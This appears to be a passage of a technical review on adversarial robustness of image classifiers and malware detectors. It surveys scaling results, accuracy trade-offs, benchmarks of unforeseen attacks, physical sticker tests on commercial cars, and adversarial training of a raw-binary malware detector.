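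The last edit in the table comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Just before each activation function, the method replaces the values in each channel (the output of one filter in the network) that are close to the channel's training-set average with that average. If the average is 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.1, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. Amini and colleagues argue that such small variations carry little information about the label but give an attacker something to exploit. The gradient is zero inside the cut-off, as it is for a model that rounds its inputs, so a developer who copies the method should attack the result with BPDA as well as AutoAttack.

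On ImageNet at 4/255, the largest model in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.6% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) then found that minor changes to the architecture and training had a large effect. The most important was replacing a vision transformer's first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with convolutional layers. By 2024 the leaderboard's record was 59.6%, and the MeanSparse edit raised it to 62.1%, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%.

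*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a better ImageNet result than those in Bunzel's list. A network with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned web images and then on ImageNet, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, according to the results table on the project's code page (UCSC-VLAA, 2024). To save compute, the team trained mostly on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then finished with a short period of full-size pictures and stronger attacks. In a test on a smaller network, training first on pictures of half the width and height cut the compute to a quarter and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the full-size stage, accuracy under PGD was 39.3%.

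### Larger networks or more images?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far scale alone could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. Training used TRADES with ten-step PGD, and with few exceptions each network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

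$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. With imperfect images, B and E depend on image quality. The formula predicted the results well for two sets of generated images not used in the fit.

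According to the fit, network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. The first of the 2023 records in the table came from a network too large for its data. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their 73.7% model used 500 million training samples. By the same formula, a developer can halve the size of the best network for about 10% more training compute, which is often worthwhile because the smaller network is cheaper to run after release.

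The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The prediction is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could level off higher or reach 90% much sooner.

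### Images that no longer fit their label

The researchers then checked whether people could do better than 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later labelled the originals too.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they and GPT-4 had also classified all 7,371 images on which the attack failed correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5% for the people and 85.3% for GPT-4.

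The attack changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. One image of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to the labellers. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

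The study is small, and the labellers knew what it was for. They also made mistakes on the original images, so the attack explains only about six of the 9.5 points they lost. The attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often. The close match between the human result and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly luck. But the invalid images do exist, and they contradict the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that no allowed change alters the correct label.

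A developer who uses this budget should therefore not aim for 100%. A score well above 90% would be a reason to suspect the attack, because a model should not keep the label "horse" on a picture that no longer shows a horse. Having people look at a sample of the successful attacks also helps, as does reporting robust accuracy with and without the invalid images. Excluding the invalid images raises the 73.7% model to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The records are the wrong comparison for a small network. A network about the size of ResNet-18 reached 58.5% with 100 million generated images, and the 98 models on this leaderboard track average 53.4%.

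Invalid images may also harm training. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training can produce them too, so the network learns from images with the wrong label.

Later work suggests that even a model with human-level robust accuracy might not classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet models confidently labeled differently. Sixty people chose between the two models' labels. Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched a person's choice about half of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched it about 86% of the time.

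The average is one half by design, because exactly one of the two models must agree with each choice. But no model did clearly better than the others, as a model that saw like a person would have. Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### The price in clean accuracy

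Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with the published accuracy of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the averages for each track of the leaderboard.

| Track | Robust models | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
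| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

About half of the matches (94 of 184) are approximate. Nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, a popular large network, so Bunzel used the figure for the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but they use accuracies from an older training recipe. An ordinary model trained with a modern recipe would probably do better, which would make the loss in accuracy larger.

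*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* allows a cleaner comparison because it reports results for the same three networks under standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy by about 10 points.

Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The billion-weight network's 83.9% exceeds the 82.7% that the largest network in *A Light Recipe* reached with ordinary training. But the billion-weight network had about a thousand times as many training images, and an ordinary network with the same data would probably have done better still.

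### Is the loss unavoidable?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a theorem that, for some kinds of data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many features that each predict the label weakly, but every robust classifier has to ignore those features.

Suppose one feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the attacker can't change it within the budget. Another 1,000 independent features each have a mean of +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Classifying by any one of these is right only 54% of the time, but classifying by their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can lower every value by 0.2 can give a cat's weak features the same distribution as a dog's. The classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, and no other classifier can safely use those features either. The best accuracy under this attack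 is 90%, from using the strong feature alone.

Others blame the classifiers. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe a result by Nakkiran for linear classifiers on one particular problem:

$$(\text{error under attack})+(\text{ordinary error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, for example, a linear classifier with an ordinary error of 1% would fail on at least 90% of attacked inputs. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could have both.

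For two classes and a classifier that can draw its decision boundary anywhere, Morris and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best robust boundary can lie from the boundary of the most accurate classifier possible. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times the budget ε. If it has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε, because robust training tends to round the corners off. Reducing ε to a quarter of its size therefore reduces the first limit to a quarter and the second to half.

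This is consistent with the example with 1,000 weak features, where the budget is as large as the difference between the classes, so a limit proportional to ε allows a large loss. The theorem is also of little use for real image classifiers. For smooth boundaries, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. With d input values, the version for finite training data requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

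Experiments suggest that current training methods cause part of the loss of clean accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked at CIFAR-10 training images that the model classified correctly but that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. When they trained with much weaker attacks on these images only, robust accuracy hardly changed and clean accuracy improved. Weakening the attacks on all the other images instead seriously reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness.

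*Generalist++* (2025) also improved both robust and clean accuracy compared with standard adversarial training. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, its method raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5%, which recovers a small part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually loses.

Two other 2026 papers describe how the conflict can arise. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. An example is hard here if the signal that separates the classes is smaller than the attacker's budget. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) points to the network's last layer, which usually multiplies the features by weights. The multiplication makes the layer sensitive both to small differences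 between classes and to an attacker's changes. A last layer that measures the distance to each class's average is less sensitive, but it separates the classes less well. In Wang's first comparison, an ordinarily trained network with such a layer stayed accurate under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD relies on gradients, so the result needs a black-box check before anyone treats it as robustness.

Some loss is therefore unavoidable for some data and budgets, but the losses in Bunzel's table are probably larger than necessary. People still recognise most of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that a much better combination of clean and robust accuracy is possible there, although no known training method achieves it.

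### Deciding whether the repair is worthwhile

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, some of which are attacks within the budget that always fool the ordinary model. The table compares two repairs. The first replaces an ordinary model with 96.0% clean accuracy, the median of Bunzel's matched figures, with the best CIFAR-10 model, which has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. The second uses the averages for that track, a 7.6-point loss in clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy.

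| Attacked inputs | Best model: extra ordinary errors | Best model: attacks withstood | Average model: extra ordinary errors | Average model: attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 240 | 8 | 758 | 5 |
| 100 (1%) | 238 | 75 | 751 | 53 |
| 300 (3%) | 233 | 226 | 736 | 160 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 216 | 753 | 683 | 534 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 192 | 1,506 | 607 | 1,069 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the best robust model breaks even with an ordinary model only when about 3.1% of inputs are attacks, and the average robust model at about 12.4%. The first figure rises to 7.3% when the comparison is with the most accurate ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which is 99.5% accurate.

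Errors are rarely equally harmful. If a successful attack does as much harm as k ordinary errors, the repair is worthwhile when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell+k\,g}$$

where ℓ is the loss of clean accuracy and g is the gain in robust accuracy. With k = 10, the thresholds fall to 0.3% for the best model and 1.4% for the average one. For a photo-sorting app that nobody has a reason to attack, neither repair makes sense. For a filter that faces attackers every day, both may.

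The table measures robustness per image rather than per attacker. Even the best model fails on about a quarter of attacked images, so an attacker who can try several will probably get one through. If one success is enough, the developer should base g on the share of attackers who give up or run out of attempts before succeeding, which may be much smaller than 75%.

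## Whether the gain carries over to other attacks and ordinary errors

The best robust CIFAR-10 model classifies about three quarters of test images correctly under the standard ℓ∞ attack. But an attacker can warp the image or shift its colours instead, and ordinary users may send photographs taken in fog. Adversarial training gives some protection against other attacks but very little against the worst of them, and it usually doesn't help with ordinary changes in the data.

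### Nine types of attack

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types limited the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the change to the picture (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). Two moved pixels or warped the picture, two altered its compressed JPEG version, and one shifted its colours. The last limited LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. None of the models had trained on all nine types.

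Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the researchers compared each model h with a specialist:

$$\text{score}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here acc(h, P) is the model's accuracy under attack P, and acc*(P) is the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, trained on that attack. If the model has 30% accuracy and the ResNet-18 has 60%, the model scores 50.

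The best average score was 67.8, for a model trained against all three norms with extra data. A model trained only against ℓ2 changes, with a million generated images, came second with 65.4. But when Dai and colleagues scored each model on its worst attack, the best score was 3.3. Since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, this model got at most 3.3% of images right under that attack, compared with 10% for a classifier that labels every image "cat".

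Scoring a model by the worst of 180 attacks is harsh, since one collapse can ruin the score. But the collapses follow a pattern, with attacks that move pixels generally the hardest to withstand. No model averaged more than 38.5 against elastic warping. Norm budgets largely exclude such changes, as in the earlier example of the shifted edge, so a model trained within them rarely sees them.

Larger networks and more data raise robust accuracy under the attack used in training, but they did not reliably help against other attacks. Among networks trained against LPIPS changes, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against elastic warping.

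Talluri reports that leading CIFAR-10 models still show a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when they face several kinds of change. Scionis and colleagues add that a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which public benchmarks don't cover.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper they revised in 2023, collected 19 attacks that imitate effects such as snowfall, pixelation and faulty screens. Each attack has the form

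$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

where A draws the effect on image x, and δ controls its details. For snow, δ sets the intensity of each snowflake. PGD searches over δ instead of over the pixels, so the snow lands where it does the most damage. The main test averages a model's accuracy over eight of the attacks, and developers may not train on any of them.

The table gives results on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ column shows accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

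| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 changes of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
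| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The gain from adversarial training partly carries over to unforeseen attacks, on which it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.6% to at least 10%. But the ℓ∞ version raised accuracy by almost 39 points under the ℓ∞ attack and by only about 8 points under the unforeseen ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline. On ResNet-50, its whole advantage comes from one of the eight attacks, JPEG, under which the ℓ2 model got 39.7% right and the ℓ∞ model 6.9%. Across the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 and 10.4% for ℓ∞, so this evidence gives a developer who doesn't expect attacks on compressed images little reason to prefer ℓ2.

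The best model in the table, DINOv2, had no adversarial training. It was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. It also differs from the ResNet-50 in size and architecture, so we can't tell from its result which difference mattered. Two versions of ConvNeXt, with 198 million weights each, are more closely matched. The newer version, which added pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer, scored 19.1%, while the older one scored 10.6%.

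Training harder against one attack can even reduce protection against others. In the first version of their paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and compared them with specialists trained against each attack, much as *MultiRobustBench* later did. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score against six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have chosen the wrong model for a system that faces varied attacks.

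### Training against several norms at once

Training on more than one attack added little in a test by Kang and colleagues. They attacked each training image under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. This took twice the compute of ℓ2 training alone and raised the best average score against unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

Later results look better but are hard to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that learns which noise to train on so that a model withstands attacks under several norms. They report 51.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of their test, compared with 21.4% for the best model trained on a single norm. But elsewhere in the paper, models trained on a single norm reach 41.5% and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, so the real gain may be much smaller. With 50 million generated images, training on one norm reached about 51%.

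Image augmentation also helped when combined with adversarial training. The augmentation method PixMix reached only 15.0% on the same test by itself. When Kaufmann and colleagues added it to ℓ∞ training at 8/255, accuracy under the unforeseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%. Clean accuracy, which usually falls when robustness improves, also rose, from 84.3% to 87.1%.

### Updating a model as new attacks appear

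Developers can't train a model on an attack nobody has invented yet, but they can update the model once the attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied how to do this without retraining from scratch. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 changes for 100 epochs, then introduced three more attacks one at a time and trained for another 10 epochs after each.

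Training only on the newest attack made the network forget the earlier ones. To limit this, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$L+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\,\big\|z(x')-z(x)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here L is the usual loss on attacked images, z gives the logits, x′ can be any version of image x that the attack allows, the expectation averages over the training images, and λ is the penalty's weight. If an attack moves the cat photograph's logits from (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) to (1.2, 1.7, 0.4), the distance is 1.10, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.55 to the loss. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but measures distance between logits instead of probabilities.

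Dai and colleagues prove a bound that motivates its use. For a suitable loss, a model's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that the two attacks can move the logits, plus a sampling error. If neither attack can move the logits far, the model can't do well against one and very badly against the other.

The table shows accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and under StAdv, which moves pixels slightly.

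| Latest attack in training | No penalty: ℓ2 | No penalty: StAdv | With penalty: ℓ2 | With penalty: StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 69.2% | 47.3% |

In the first row, the penalty gave the network substantial protection against StAdv before it had trained on any StAdv images, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%. In the last row, the unpenalised network had lost most of the protection against StAdv that it had gained one update earlier.

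Training can also keep returning to old attacks. One version picks a known attack for each batch, favouring those on which the network currently does worst. After training on all four attacks, a network trained this way with the penalty got 34.9% of images right when tested on each image with the worst of the four, compared with 29.4% without the penalty. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks did slightly better, at 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27.

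The penalty isn't essential if the developer cares only about the final worst case. Updating without it, but always training on the worst known attack for each image, reached 36.0% worst-case accuracy in almost the same total time. However, the last update took 3.4 hours with the penalty, compared with 8.5 without it. After the initial ℓ2 training, the penalised network also got 31.3% right under the worst of the four attacks, while the ordinary network got 1.2%. These advantages may depend on the data, since on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than updating.

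### Weather, noise and new photographs

Snow that an attacker places flake by flake lowers a model's accuracy much more than random snow does. In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, random versions of their attacks lowered accuracy only moderately, and models that did well on them also tended to do well on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with ordinary corruptions. The optimised versions behaved more like norm attacks. A gain against adversarial snow therefore doesn't show that a model will be more accurate in a real snowstorm.

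The benefit of adversarial training depends on the effect, even for the optimised versions. Training ResNet-50 against ℓ∞ changes raised its accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% under adversarial snow and from 0.3% to 5.2% under adversarial pixelation. Under Gabor noise, a pattern that covers parts of the image, accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Kang and colleagues found more favourable results in their 2019 experiments, which used fewer classes and a range of strengths. ℓ2 training helped substantially against snow, Gabor noise and elastic warping, but not against fog.

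Adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to natural changes, meaning those that no attacker has chosen. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes when the architecture stayed the same. Pretraining on more data, or without labels, significantly improved robustness to natural changes.

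In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, often carried over little or not at all to the differences that arise when people collect new photographs. Most techniques for improving robustness gave no protection against these differences. The main exception they found was training on larger and more diverse datasets.

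A developer who repeats this comparison must account for differences in clean accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model gets 76% on the original test set and 64% on new photographs, while its adversarially trained version gets 64% and 53%. The second model loses 11 points instead of 12, but it makes more mistakes on both sets. The smaller drop is evidence of robustness only if ordinary models that get 64% on the original test set usually score below 53% on the new photographs.

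*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured whether protection against attacks survives when the photographs change, using 23 changes in the data and six unforeseen types of attack. Robust accuracy generalised poorly to the changed data, but across 706 models it followed an almost perfect linear trend with robust accuracy on the original test. The more robust of two models on the original test will therefore usually still be the more robust one on changed data, although neither will reach its original score. Extra data, image augmentation, newer architectures and some penalties in training improved the results.

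Adversarial training can keep some of its value when attackers are present and the data change. If the only concern is unfamiliar photographs, a developer should first try collecting more varied training images.

### Agreement with people

A model might withstand small changes because it has learned to classify pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the 1,008 generated pictures and 60 participants described earlier. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 on ImageNet. For each pair of models, they chose two of eight classes, such as lion, race car and container ship, and searched for a picture x that the first model would label A and the second would label B. The search minimised

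$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the two models' probabilities. If each model gives its own target a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other only 0.1, it is 2.31, so the search favours pictures on which both models are confident.

The search adjusted the input to an image generator, including the mix of the two classes, rather than altering pixels directly. It tried 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The researchers kept three pictures for each of the six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two labels and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

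On pictures from disagreements that involved the model being compared, each of the four models agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture matched the individual's answer 86% of the time.

This is a severe test because the search targets each model's least human-like judgments. Most ordinary photographs are easy for both people and good models, so agreement on them is little evidence of where a model places the boundary between two classes. If two models both placed it where people do, they could not confidently disagree, and the search would find nothing.

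The method fixed the average score of the four models at 50%, but individual models could still score far from chance. In simulations where people's choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, so the other three would have averaged about 38%.

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the result either. When all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models scored between 48.0% and 52.6%, compared with about 93% for other people's majority judgment. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, and the transformers showed no clear match.

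The same four models did better on pictures designed to make other models disagree, matching people's judgments between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. The 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures matched them between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. Much of the original mismatch was therefore specific to the models the search targeted, just as some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one trained network.

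This milder result is also the fairer comparison with people, because an individual person might have similar quirks, but nobody could run the same search to find them. Even so, the 17 models' average agreement with people was 14 points lower than agreement among people. The models agreed with one another only 67% of the time, so they didn't share an alternative way of classifying the pictures.

Other experiments support the view that robust models learn more human-like features. Reznik and colleagues cite work by Tsipras, Feather, Gaziv and others in which pictures designed to change a robust network's output or internal activity had corresponding effects on people. Similar pictures changed activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, and a 2026 study found that robust networks gave stronger control over this activity than ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment on digits and CIFAR-10, when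 a robust and an ordinary model disagreed about a generated picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

These findings are compatible, because a model can respond to many of the same features as people and still put the boundary between two classes somewhere else. Adversarial training only requires the label to stay the same within a small distance of each training photograph, and the generated pictures can lie far outside those regions. Among the 17 models, agreement with people had no clear relationship with size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy, though such a small sample could easily miss a weak one.

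Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what pictures of each class look like, instead of only learning to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but whether they would do so on a dataset as large as ImageNet is still untested.

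## What happens with systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a research model on its own. In a product, the classifier is one part of a larger system, with cameras or file scanners before it and other checks after it. Tekeste and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system. The other parts of the system can protect a weak classifier, but it can also undermine them.

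### Traffic signs on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, using printed signs that consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work across products. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to stop the cars from detecting signs by using patterned stickers.

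The team chose three published attacks that had transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three after consulting the original researchers. They generated stickers for the signs using two research detectors, without access to the cars' software, and drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two research detectors gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times. The cars recognised every sign that had no stickers.

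| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations both worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition, in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published success rate, and its inventors had reported success against one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

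Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success for any one combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. But 84 failures in 84 runs make it very unlikely that these attacks generally work on the cars tested. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they drove only one model from each of four brands.

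Wang and colleagues found that the attacks probably failed because of how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time and cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If an attack works with a probability of 90% at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout the approach only 35% of the time. Moments close together are not independent, so the true drop may be smaller, but research papers usually report an average over moments, which doesn't show the drop at all. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% by the usual measures to 6.6% or less, even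 with full access to the model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it recognised its stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, and the car that the stickers fooled has memory. The cars' detectors probably also differ from the research models in ways that stop some attacks from transferring.

The same memory makes it easier to fool a car with a forged sign, because the car has to make only one mistake. An attack with a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent moments succeeds at least once 65% of the time. The road test covered only attacks that hide signs, so its low success rate does not apply to forged signs, nor does it show that the cars' classifiers are robust. A manufacturer that used gradients to search its own model would probably find many failures that the stickers missed, and would then have to check which of them also occur in a moving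 car.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, review a wider range of attacks. They rate the skill needed to fool a camera as low, because a printed patch in its line of sight can be enough. Attacks on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, can require a calibrated laser. An attacker doesn't need to get inside the vehicle and can reuse a cheap object in many places. However, many of the demonstrations they describe used research detectors, a driving simulator or a scale model. The two well-known accidents they mention, involving a Tesla and an Uber test car, were perception failures, not attacks.

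Commercial vehicles also differ too much for one result to cover them all. Gupta and Passerone list recent Teslas with 8 to 11 outside cameras and no LiDAR, and Waymo robotaxis with 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radar units. The effect of an attack also depends on how the software combines the sensor data. A disturbance in one sensor can spread to the combined representation of the road if the software merges raw data or features early, while software that first produces a separate decision from each sensor's data can compare those decisions.

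According to the review, defences tend to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and slow the system down, which is a serious problem for a vehicle that must react in real time. The delay probably comes mainly from defences that clean the input. Adversarial training doesn't slow the released network unless the developer also makes it larger.

### Malware detectors

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) measured how much adversarial training helps MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. They used three kinds of attack that have full access to the network and are designed to keep the program working. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves code within the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes to the end.

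Training on adversarial examples had previously been impractical because generating them took too long. The first attack took an average of 74 minutes per program, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited the first two attacks to at most ten iterations during training, removed inefficient code, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel workers. These changes reduced the time for a pass to between one and ten days.

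The test used 100 malicious programs that were not used to train the detectors, with up to 200 iterations per attack. An attack succeeded if it lowered the program's score below the detector's threshold, which was set so that the detector mistakenly flagged 0.1% of benign programs. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original detector | Best result from training on that attack | Training on all three attacks |
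|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent instructions | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Moved code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Appended bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

The training examples had to come from a search for changes that lowered the detector's score. When Lucas and colleagues trained on code moved at random instead, the success rate of the moved-code attack fell only from 90% to 78%. Training on random changes of the first kind didn't help at all.

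The researchers held false alarms at 0.1% for every detector, so the drawback of training on attacks appears as missed malware. The original detector caught 96.1% of unmodified malicious programs, and the one trained on all three attacks caught 91.2%. Out of 10,000 malicious programs, it would miss about 880 instead of 390. Training on either of the first two attacks alone lowered detection by only about a percentage point, but training on appended bytes lowered it to 90.1%. When the training examples included larger amounts of appended bytes, detection fell to 17% and attacks became more successful.

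By the earlier break-even formula, these figures mean that the detector trained on all three attacks catches more malware than the original once attackers use the moved-code attack on roughly 6% of malicious programs, assuming every missed program is equally harmful. Training on the attacks also partly protected the detector against changes that Lucas and colleagues had not used in training, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. Accuracy under a combination of these changes rose from 23% to 49%, although some of them occasionally broke the programs.

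Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) worked on reducing the computation further in a later paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. Developers usually train several candidate detectors, then attack each one to find the most robust. The team found measurements that can identify it with about 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

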